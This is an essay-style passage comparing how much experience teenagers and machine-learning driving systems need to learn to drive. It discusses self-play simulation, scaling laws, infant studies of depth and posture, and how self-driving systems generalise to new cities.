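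A network can practice dangerous situations in simulation, but the simulator contains only the information about the world that engineers or recordings put into it. A billion simulated miles may therefore hold much less information about real traffic than a million recorded ones.

The largest published experiment used no recordings of human driving at all. Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, trained a network at Apple by *self-play*, in which a system practises against copies of itself. It worked like this:

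1. A simulator called Gigaflow runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. They share eight maps, with 136 kilometres of road in all, which the simulator randomly stretches and flips.
2. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. It receives the outline of the road and the positions and speeds of its neighbours, but not where they intend to go.
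3. Each road user gets places to reach and its own mix of rewards and penalties, for things such as arriving, colliding, leaving the lane and running a red light. Some therefore drive cautiously, and a few drive against the traffic.
4. The training program throws away up to 80% of the experience, mostly ordinary driving whose outcome the network could already predict.

A full run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or 9,500 years of continuous driving, in under ten days on one machine with eight processors. It cost under $8,000, based on the researchers' price of less than $5 per million kilometres.

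The network then beat the best earlier systems on three driving benchmarks without training on any of them, even though each of those systems had been built for a single benchmark. On a benchmark made from Waymo's recordings, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes. The researchers examined each collision and judged that the network could have avoided only five. Most of the rest came from other simulated cars swerving into it or from scenes that began with a collision already under way.

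In a longer test, the network averaged 17.5 years of driving between incidents. But it was driving among copies of itself, which had all learned the same habits, and human drivers are less cooperative. The result has also been hard to match. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) reports that its self-play models performed worse than Gigaflow.

A planner can drive well on these benchmarks with far less than 9,500 years of practice. *CaRL* (2025) describes one that scored 93.1 on one of them, against Gigaflow's 93.8, using the same learning algorithm and a thousandth of the data. If each sample covered as much time as one of Gigaflow's, the planner practised for about 83,000 hours, slightly less than a childhood. The two projects used similar amounts of computing because Gigaflow generates experience much faster. Each hour of practice took so little computing that the Apple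 team had little reason to limit it, and the same was true of the researchers who trained ANYmal to walk.

### Thirty minutes or 63 years

The size of the gap can depend heavily on what counts as a sample, as Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) show in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Networks that learn only by self-play may learn habits that work among themselves but not among people, such as squeezing through narrow spaces. The researchers corrected this with 30 minutes of recorded human driving.

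They first trained a small network to imitate those 30 minutes. They then trained a second network by self-play, with a reward of +1 for reaching its destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. A further penalty grew as its choices departed from the imitator's:

total loss = self-play loss + λ × (difference from the imitator)

The weight λ sets how strongly the human example pulls on the network.

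The researchers tested the resulting system in recorded scenes, where the other road users repeated what real people had done. It caused collisions in 0.7% of the scenes, compared with 2.1% for self-play without the recordings. A leading imitation system caused collisions in 1.6% of scenes when trained on 52 days of driving, and in 12.5% when trained on only the same 30 minutes.

By one count, this network needed 30 minutes, a fortieth of the teenager's 20 hours. But it had practised for about 63 simulated years, or 556,000 hours, which is six childhoods. The 30 minutes also leave out the roads, starting positions and destinations that the simulator took from Waymo's recordings. Each test scene lasted nine seconds, and the other road users couldn't react.

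| Learner | Recorded or real driving | Other experience | Total compared with a childhood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 20 hours of practice | About 93,000 waking hours | 1 to 1 |
| Waymo's forecasting networks, 2025 | 447,000 hours | None counted | 5 to 1 |
| Gigaflow, 2025 | None | 83 million simulated hours | 890 to 1 |
| Cornelisse and colleagues' network, 2026 | 30 minutes | 556,000 simulated hours | 6 to 1 |

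The second column approximates marginal sample efficiency, and the last column compares total experience. LeCun compares the teenager's marginal figure with the machine's total. If we use totals for both, the published training sets range from a few childhoods to several hundred. The marginal figures aren't comparable, because the machines' other experience was also driving, while nearly all of the teenager's was something else.

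### The exchange of 2026

Even counting childhood, Patel finds that Waymo and Tesla needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager. That would require 93 million to 930 million hours of driving data, or 2.8 billion to 28 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. Tesla's customers have driven that far, and Waymo's simulated driving may well be in that range. Waymo's real driving is outside it, and the training set that Baniodeh and colleagues describe is about 200 times too small.

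So Patel's range fairly describes how much driving the companies can draw on, but it is a poor guide to how much they needed. Gigaflow alone had roughly a thousand times as much driving as it needed for one benchmark, a surplus as large as the low end of the gap.

Patel's second argument, about marginal efficiency, doesn't depend on these totals. He says that even if a machine's early training makes up for what people inherit, the machine should learn later skills with little extra training, as people do. An educated person can learn a new programming language without a hundred professors, but AI companies still pay large numbers of experts to write examples for each skill they want a model to have.

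*Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* gives examples of models learning quickly. A large language model can often use an unfamiliar notation after seeing it once, or follow the instructions for new software after reading them once. This differs from learning during training, because the model works from text in its prompt and its parameters don't change. Patel's evidence is also about what companies buy, and a company that earns billions from a skill may pay for far more examples than the model needs.

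Driving offers a clearer example of a second stage of training that needs little computation. Baniodeh and colleagues first trained networks to predict how everyone on the road would move. They then trained the networks to follow a planned route, using no more than about a thousandth of the first stage's computation. A teenager's driving lessons take up about 1/4,700 of their waking life. The proportions are similar enough to show that a machine can also learn a new task quickly after long preparation, though the networks' preparation was much closer to the new task than a childhood is.

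The LessWrong post attributes most of the remaining difference to priors, world models and brain size. Its best example for world models is Dreamer 4, a system that learned to simulate the video game Minecraft from 2,500 hours of recorded play. It needed the player's keystrokes for only 100 of those hours to learn most of what each action would do. It then practised inside its own simulation and learned to find diamonds without playing the real game. LeCun recommends learning in this order. But the post also points out that Waymo and Tesla already train in world models, so the lack of one can't explain why their systems use so much data.

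### Byrnes's challenge

In Byrnes's version of the comparison, the machine gets 18 years of general experience before its 30 hours in a real car. He says no known algorithm could then drive as well as a person. He thinks neither the size of the necessary network nor the cost of the computing explains this. His main evidence is that "surely somebody would have done that already".

The absence of such a system is some evidence, because a company that could teach a car a new country's roads in 30 hours would have a great advantage. But it is weaker evidence than it looks. A simulator can supply thousands of years of driving practice for less than the price of a used car, so engineers have little reason to find out whether exploring Minecraft would help. And nobody has collected 18 years of one learner's experience for a machine to train on.

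Cornelisse and colleagues' network combines decades of virtual experience with a short period of real data. This is roughly the mixture Byrnes describes, although the real data came first. All of the virtual experience was driving, so the network provides little evidence on the question he cares about most, which is whether general experience can prepare a machine to drive.

The post's author answered that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, the Atari-playing system, had a 60% chance of learning to drive as well as a human from about two years of varied real driving. The author expected the network to need over a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current in-car computer.

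Two years of continuous driving is about 17,500 hours, nearly 900 times the teenager's practice but less than a fifth of a childhood. If the prediction is right, the machine would learn far less efficiently than a person when only driving practice is counted, but more efficiently when childhood is included, at least if it had no other training first. The author also accepted that a few ideas are missing, especially for navigation and for world models that carry over to new situations. By then the disagreement with Byrnes had narrowed to how unfamiliar those ideas will be and how much computing they will take.

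### What the senses supply

Comparing hours treats a second of sight and a second of recorded traffic as equal, so some researchers have tried to improve the comparison by counting bits. LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old's eyes have sent the brain over a million gigabytes, about 50 times as much as the text used to train a large language model. The LessWrong post uses a rate of 10 bits a second for each nerve fibre instead of his 10 bytes, based on measurements from guinea pigs, and still estimates a total of about 300,000 gigabytes by the age of 12.

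Patel puts everything a person senses before adulthood at tens to hundreds of billions of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models process. At the post's figure of four bits per token of text, 100 billion tokens is only 50 gigabytes. The two estimates of a childhood differ by a factor of about 6,000, probably because one counts what the optic nerve carries and the other allows for how repetitive it is. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, an essay on why brains and networks learn differently, argues that the raw count means very little because someone looking at a screen in a quiet room receives nearly the same picture all day. Long stretches of recorded driving are repetitive too. Since estimates in bytes can differ by a factor of thousands, bytes are no better than hours for settling an argument about a gap of that size.

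Blind and deaf people provide a more direct test, because they should be much less capable if the quantity of sensory data made people intelligent. Patel says their general intelligence is the same as anyone else's. Byrnes makes the same point about people who are blind from birth or both deaf and blind, and guesses that sight supplies over 99% of the data that reaches the brain. The essay on catapulting is more cautious, and says that fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, often remains normal. None of them gives test results, but the broad observation is hard to dispute, and it is good evidence against explaining human intelligence in general by the volume of data from the eyes.

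Evidence from people who lack a sense is less informative about driving. Byrnes makes an exception for tasks where the missing sense is directly relevant, and driving is one of the clearest examples. Blind people can't take driving lessons, so we can't find out how many they would need. A more informative case would be someone who sees well now but couldn't see during childhood. If that person also learned to drive in 20 hours, sixteen years of visual experience would matter little.

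Deaf people drive, which suggests that hearing sound in childhood isn't essential. Blind people learn by touch and by walking around how rooms are laid out and how objects move when pushed. Some of what a driver knows about space may therefore need much less data than the eyes supply. The kind of experience may matter more than the amount, as it seemed to for the rats that grew up in large cages full of toys.

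### What a larger network could save

The remaining explanation is size, since larger networks usually learn more from each example and the brain has far more connections than any driving system has parameters. Patel compares the brain's roughly 100 trillion synapses with about 5 trillion parameters in a leading language model, a ratio of 20 to one. He argues that no increase in size could close the gap, based on a formula that can be checked.

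Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They found that a model's error, or loss, roughly followed

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that would remain even for a perfect model, because nobody can predict every next word. The second term is the error added by the model's limited size, and the third is the error added by limited data. The formula is often called Chinchilla, after the researchers' best model.

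The computation needed for training is roughly proportional to N × D. Suppose an engineer has a fixed amount of computation and has divided it in the best way between size and data. Making the model 1% larger and the data 1% smaller should then neither help nor hurt, which requires

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The penalty for size is therefore β/α times the penalty for data. Now let the model grow without limit. Its size penalty disappears, and the data penalty can rise to take its place without increasing the total error. If D′ is the smaller amount of data that gives the same error as before,

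B/D′^β = (1 + β/α) × B/D^β

and so

D/D′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β)

This is the most data that extra size can save. Researchers have fitted the formula more than once, with slightly different results:

| Fit | α | β | Largest possible saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 8.5 times |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, 2023 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 7.1 times |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 7.1 times |

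The last row, from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), is the most careful fit of the original experiments. That paper reconstructed the data from a published graph and found that the original fitting program had stopped too early. The middle row comes from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which set the two exponents equal.

Patel's "factor of ~10" is therefore about right, if slightly generous. A model only 20 times larger, to match his figure for the brain, would save even less data, needing about a quarter as much by Besiroglu and colleagues' numbers. If the formula applied to people, size would explain only a small part of a gap of thousands of times.

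One good reason to doubt that it applies so neatly is that the limit describes an infinitely large model, which is far outside the range of the experiments. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) supports the formula's advice on how to balance size and data, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions of error get worse the further they extend beyond the models used to fit it.

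The formula's constants also come from text. Different constants could change the nature of the result, though Patel says they wouldn't. If α and β were both 0.1, the saving would be a factor of 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. For driving, Baniodeh and colleagues found that the growth exponent for the best model size is about 1.4 to 1.5 times the one for the best amount of data, which implies a β/α of about 1.4. Extra size could then cut the data needed by a factor of up to 11 if β were the same as for text, or up to 85 if β were 0.2.

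Patel's calculation also assumes that the engineer was free to choose the size of the model. The LessWrong post says that driving is different because the network has to fit in the car. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for at most 32 billion parameters at four bits each. The brain has about 4,700 times as many synapses, though the post acknowledges that counting one synapse as one parameter is very uncertain. Engineers who can't enlarge the network have to make up for it with more data, which makes the possible data saving from a larger network much greater. By Besiroglu and colleagues' numbers, if a network is trained on 100 times the ideal amount of data for its size, a network of unlimited size could match it with about 1/180 as much data.

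This makes size a more plausible explanation for driving than for language, but the sizes of actual driving networks give it little support. Baniodeh and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, the best network for predicting traffic was about 50 times smaller than the best language model. Their largest network had 118 million parameters, which would take up less than a quarter of a gigabyte at two bytes each. Gigaflow's network had six million parameters and Cornelisse and colleagues' had 650,000, so all three would fit easily in the memory of a Tesla's computer.

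However, those networks only chose where to go, using information about what was on the road supplied by another system or a simulator. Recognizing from camera images that a man in the road is directing traffic, or that a mattress is about to slide off a roof rack, could require a far larger network. None of these experiments tested how much less data a larger network would need to learn that part of driving.

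## How far a learned skill carries over

Generalisation is how well a person or machine copes when conditions change. One way to measure it is to compare how well a driver performs in the city where they practised and in a city that is new to them. Comparing hours of practice measures only sample efficiency, or how long people and machines take to learn.

Sutskever thinks generalisation is the more basic problem. He told Patel that today's models "just generalize dramatically worse than people", and compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. He thinks a second student, who practises for 100 hours and also does well, will probably have the better career.

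How well a skill carries over depends on how much has changed. A driver who brakes for a pedestrian in an unfamiliar coat is meeting a new example of something familiar. Snow, a hired car or traffic on the other side of the road changes the conditions, and towing a caravan is almost a new task. A machine could handle new examples as well as people do and still fail when the conditions or the task change. The comparison also assumes that people generalise well, and studying infants is a good way to check that.

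### Infants at the edge of a drop

Infants learn to sit before they learn to crawl, so for some weeks they are practised at one and new to the other. *Specificity of Learning* (Adolph, 2000) used this period to test whether an infant who can judge a drop while sitting can also judge it while crawling. The 19 nine-month-olds had been sitting for 104 days on average and crawling for 45. On the same visit, each infant sat at the edge of a gap 76 centimetres deep and leaned out for a toy, and also crawled towards a toy on the far side. There was no safety glass, so an experimenter caught any infant who fell.

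The researchers varied the gap from 0 to 90 centimetres to find the widest one each infant could manage on at least two-thirds of attempts. This limit averaged 26.6 centimetres for sitting and 10.1 for crawling. When the gap was too wide, the infants fell on 19% of trials while sitting and 61% while crawling. Six infants tried every gap when crawling, including the 90-centimetre one. A second experiment, with 17 infants and an improved apparatus, had the same result. Eight of those infants fell into the widest gap when crawling but not when sitting.

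An earlier study by Adolph followed infants from crawling to walking. In their first weeks of crawling, they plunged headfirst down slopes that were far too steep. Over the following weeks, they learned to avoid these slopes or slide down them. When they began to walk, they tried to walk down the same slopes, and they took as long to learn as they had when crawling.

Infants do, however, adapt well to new problems within a posture they have practised. *Learning to Move* (Adolph, 2008) reports that experienced infants judged slopes, gaps and bridges sensibly the first time they saw them. When researchers put lead weights in shoulder packs worn by walking infants, the infants treated slopes they could normally manage as too steep. Some infants crossed a narrow bridge by leaning back on a wobbly rubber handrail like a windsurfer. Adolph concludes that infants learn how to work out what their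 bodies can do, and must relearn this for each posture because each one involves different muscles, a different view and a different way of balancing.

Other researchers dispute how complete the break between postures is. In *The Effect of Specific Locomotor Experiences on Infants’ Avoidance Behaviour* (2020), Burnay, Cordovil and colleagues tested 58 crawlers and 44 walkers on a platform 75 centimetres high, with a loose safety harness instead of an adult beside them. On the real drop, 31% of the crawlers and 36% of the walkers fell. Walkers who had crawled for longer before walking were less likely to fall. The walkers who fell and those who didn't had the same average walking experience, 1.86 months. If walkers had to learn about drops from scratch, those who had been walking longer should have fallen less often.

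That last result is weak. With age held constant, each extra month of crawling multiplied the estimated odds of staying on the platform by 1.46, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.87 to 2.42, so crawling may have made no difference. Burnay and colleagues also tested each infant only once on each of two drops, one of them filled with water, while Adolph's team used dozens of trials. In a 2013 study by Kari Kretch and Adolph, 63% of new walkers tried to walk over a 90-centimetre drop that no experienced crawler would attempt. Some of what infants learn as crawlers probably carries over to walking, but the gap experiments show that infants can lose much of their caution when they adopt a new posture.

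These infants somewhat weaken the contrast with LeCun's machine, which keeps driving off the cliff, because they repeated their mistakes too. When an infant fell into a gap and Adolph's team immediately offered the same gap again, the infant tried to cross it 88% of the time. The infants had been able to see depth for months, so watching the world hadn't been enough to keep them from the edge. But they give some support to LeCun's broader view that animals learn a great deal without reward or punishment. The infants who judged drops well had learned to through weeks of uneventful practice on safe floors, and their experience of falling made no measurable difference.

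### What adults carry over

Adults adapt faster than infants, but they can also learn a correction that works for only one way of moving. People who throw at a target while wearing prism glasses, which shift everything they see to one side, miss at first and correct their aim over a few dozen throws. When they take the glasses off, they miss in the other direction, as the goldfish seemed to do when their steering returned to normal. For some people, a correction learned throwing overhand doesn't carry over to underhand throws with the same arm.

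Changing cars also set some new drivers back. Seven of the 13 in Day and colleagues' study reported this, and one said it was "like learning to drive again" because the clutch engaged at a different point. A few of the 13 also struggled on unlit roads at night, where they found it hard to judge their car's size.

Experienced drivers seem to manage larger changes. A British tourist can hire a car in Boston and drive on the right without a lesson. The controls are on the other side of the car and traffic comes from unfamiliar directions, but most of the tourist's skill still applies. The tourist also has an advantage over an infant on a slope, because somebody can explain the change in a sentence. However, people who can drive abroad may not drive as safely there as they do at home.

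Anticipating danger is a harder test of generalisation, because no two dangerous situations are quite alike. Researchers measure this skill, called hazard perception, by testing how well people anticipate trouble in videos of simulated traffic. Day and colleagues summarise research linking it to years of driving experience. But a small study that tested new drivers one, five and nine months after they got their licences found no substantial difference. If that is right, the skill a driver most needs in an unfamiliar situation develops long after the 20 hours are over.

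The new drivers' own accounts suggest that the ability to handle unfamiliar roads also comes with practice. At first they worried about reacting quickly enough on roads they didn't know. After a few months they said they could apply what they had learned on one kind of road to another. The Virginia teenagers had practised mostly on familiar routes, so their low incident rates with a parent in the car are weak evidence of how they would have driven in a strange city. People may generalise very well as drivers, but much of that ability comes from experience that a teenager doesn't yet have after the first 20 hours.

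### Machines in a new city

Driving systems often perform much worse when they are moved to a new city. *CityGen* (2026) attributes this to differences in appearance, road layout and traffic behaviour, and addresses the first by generating training images in the style of the new city. In *RoCA*, Yasarla, Han and colleagues (2025) developed a way to adapt systems that plan a driving path directly from sensor data. They found that their method worked much better than simply continuing to train on data from the new place.

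Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, measured how much driving skill a network lost in a new city and how much it recovered. They trained the network to imitate drivers in Boston, then tested it in a simulation of Singapore, where traffic keeps left. It reached its destination in only 42% of scenes.

The researchers then built a simulated Singapore from a map of its lanes, its speed limits and its traffic density. The network practised there by self-play, earning 1 point for reaching its destination and losing 0.75 for hitting something or leaving the road. As in Cornelisse and colleagues' experiment with 30 minutes of human driving, a penalty discouraged it from straying too far from the human habits it had already copied. Its success rate rose above 90%. Its driving also became more like that of real Singapore drivers, although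 it had never trained on recordings of them.

The original 42% probably exaggerates how badly driving systems generalise. The researchers set aside 3,200 nine-second training scenes for each city, or eight hours of driving per city. A network trained on more driving, or on several cities, might have lost less when it moved to a new one. The recovery shows that the network could adapt without new human examples, but it needed a great deal of practice, starting from 25,600 different simulated situations. A person moving from Boston to Singapore would start with a simple instruction to keep left. Wang and colleagues describe an earlier system, LLaDA, that gives a car similar help by using a language model to read the local traffic code and correct the car's plans. They say this works for explicit rules but less well for things the code doesn't cover, such as how to take an unfamiliar junction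 smoothly.

Training in more places can matter more than training on more data. In *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization* (2026), a world model trained on 63,000 scenes from varied locations did better on a data set from other American cities than models trained on either 63,000 or 200,000 scenes from a single location. The test measured how well the models picked out complicated traffic scenes, though, not how well they could drive through them. The result resembles that of the football tournament in which robots trained on toddlers' wandering paths beat robots trained on straight lines.

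### What the companies report

Companies have tried moving their driving systems to new places and vehicles on real roads. Wayve, whose car learned to follow a lane in 20 minutes in 2018, now trains a single network on driving from many countries. EV Magazine's *Wayve Generalizable AI* gives results for Wayve's move from Britain to the United States, and EVMagz gives results for its move to Japan. Wayve's *Driving the World, Sight Unseen* (2025) covers a tour of 90 cities in Europe, North America and Asia. Waymo (2026) explains how it prepared for London, and Waabi, which develops self-driving lorries, reports on switching to a new model.

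| Move | Local data | Result the company reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wayve, Britain to the United States | 100 hours, then 400 more | Five times better after the first 100 hours; a 40-fold improvement after the rest |
| Wayve, to Japan | 1% of its data after one month, 2% after three | Twice as good after one month; consistent with other countries after three |
| Wayve, 90 cities | None for 14% of the cities and very little for 47% | Over 10,000 hours of driving with a human supervisor |
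| Waymo, to London | Tens of thousands of miles by human drivers, then a simulated London | Began testing in April 2026 with a specialist at the wheel |
| Waabi, to a new lorry | None | The system could drive it |

All these figures come from the companies themselves. Wayve measured its result in Japan with what UKTN (2025) calls an internal metric, so outsiders can't tell what "twice as good" means. The account of the 90 cities doesn't include how often supervisors took over. About 13 of those cities had contributed no earlier data, but a car whose supervisor took over every few minutes there would count the same as one that needed no help.

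Autonomous Vehicle International reports that the system was approaching its British level after 500 hours of American data, collected over eight weeks. If it had improved about 40-fold by then, it first performed around a fortieth as well in America as in Britain. If the measure was distance between interventions, as is common, a car that needed help every 40 miles in Britain would at first have needed it every mile in America. No comparable figure exists for the British tourist in Boston, but a person whose driving became 40 times worse could not drive far.

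The 500 hours are 25 times the teenager's 20, but far less than the hundreds of thousands LeCun gave for learning to drive by imitation. So a widely trained machine can learn a new country's roads with a small fraction of the data needed to start from scratch. The Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan, which invests in Wayve, says the company's training data now come from more than 70 countries and that its cars have driven in over 500 cities without first being adjusted for any of them. If the cars drove well in those cities, Wayve has largely solved the problem of new streets, but the number of cities doesn't show whether they did.

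Waymo prepares for each place more thoroughly, with people driving its routes and mapping every street before a service opens (Technology Magazine's *Waymo Targets One Million Weekly Autonomous Trips by 2026*). In September 2026 the company said it had driverless operations in 15 cities and hoped to carry its first public passengers in Tokyo in 2027 (Waymo's *Opening our doors to Tokyo riders in 2027* (2026)). Semafor reported when the London tests began that one of Waymo's founders had said its driving AI was "generalizing very well". That may be true, but we can't confirm it from the number of cities, because Waymo prepared its cars for local conditions first.

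It is also hard to tell from the London mileage how much the cars had to learn. At 12.5 miles per hour, 10,000 to 100,000 miles would take 800 to 8,000 hours. Some of that driving went into understanding the city and some into building the simulation. A cautious company would do a lot of it even if its cars could already handle London, to prove that they could, which a person who moves there doesn't have to do before driving.

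Waabi says its system needed no new data from real roads or simulation to drive the new lorry, and compares this with people, who "don't have to relearn how to drive" in a new vehicle. But the new drivers in northern England struggled with an unfamiliar clutch, which suggests that beginners do have some relearning to do. A computer that controls a vehicle electronically has no clutch pedal to get used to, so it may well handle this kind of change better than a beginner.

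Weather is harder to assess. Wayve mentions driving through storms in Montana, but doesn't report how much worse its cars drove in them. So there is no measurement of cars to compare with Meta AI's example of a teenager who has never driven on snow but knows to slow down. That example is also an illustration, not a measured result.

### Familiar things in unfamiliar places

Some failures involve ordinary objects. In May 2024 an empty Waymo car in Phoenix was pulling over in an alley when it hit a wooden telephone pole. Telephone poles are common, but this one stood level with the roadway, without a kerb in front. A person who had only seen poles behind kerbs would still know not to drive into one. Waymo changed its software to treat such poles as more dangerous, added the edge of the alley to its map, and recalled all 672 of its cars to install the changes.

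The repair reached the whole fleet, whereas a teenager who hits a pole teaches nobody else to avoid it. But a repair can be too narrow. In late 2025 Waymo updated its software after its cars had driven past stopped school buses in Austin. The city's school district reported further cases after the update, and the company announced a recall that December. A learner driver can read the rule about school buses in one sentence of a handbook, though plenty of human drivers who know the rule still break it.

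Variety can also help robots that work indoors. In 2025 the company Physical Intelligence tested robots that tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes where they had never trained. As the researchers added more homes to the training data, the robots did better in new ones. With about 100 homes, they did roughly as well as robots that had also trained in the test homes. The jobs were familiar, though, and Sutskever's remark to Patel about robots was about learning new ones. He said that training a robot in the real world to pick up a new skill as quickly as a person "seems very out of reach".

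### Do people really generalise better at driving?

Sutskever's statement was about AI models in general. When the conversation turned to teenage drivers, he called people's robustness "staggering" but gave no measurements of it.

He seems to be right about systems trained in one city or country. The Boston network failed in most of its Singapore scenes, and Wayve's system was far worse in America than in Britain until it had local data. Experienced people cope with such moves well enough that governments let visitors drive. The evidence doesn't settle the matter for systems trained in many countries, because the companies don't publish how much worse their cars drive in a new place. The comparison also depends on which people we choose, since an adult who has driven for 20 years in many cities has had varied training too, and would probably drive better in an unfamiliar place than a new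 driver would.

None of this evidence comes from testing people and machines on the same change. A suitable experiment would take new drivers, experienced drivers and a driving system that perform equally well in one city. It would then move them to a city none had seen and measure how many more mistakes each made and how many hours each needed to return to its earlier performance. Repeating the experiment with snow, and again with a different vehicle, would show whether an advantage in one kind of change extends to the others.

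Running this experiment on real roads would be slow. The Virginia teenagers had 12 to 17 crashes and near-crashes per 1,000 hours, so 100 similar drivers driving ten hours each would have about 15 in total. Even if a new city doubled the rate, the difference would be barely distinguishable from chance. A simulator could present many more hazards per hour, as hazard-perception tests already do. The experimenters would also have to decide how much to tell the learners beforehand. If they told the people that traffic in the new city keeps left, they would need to give the machine the same information in a form it could use.
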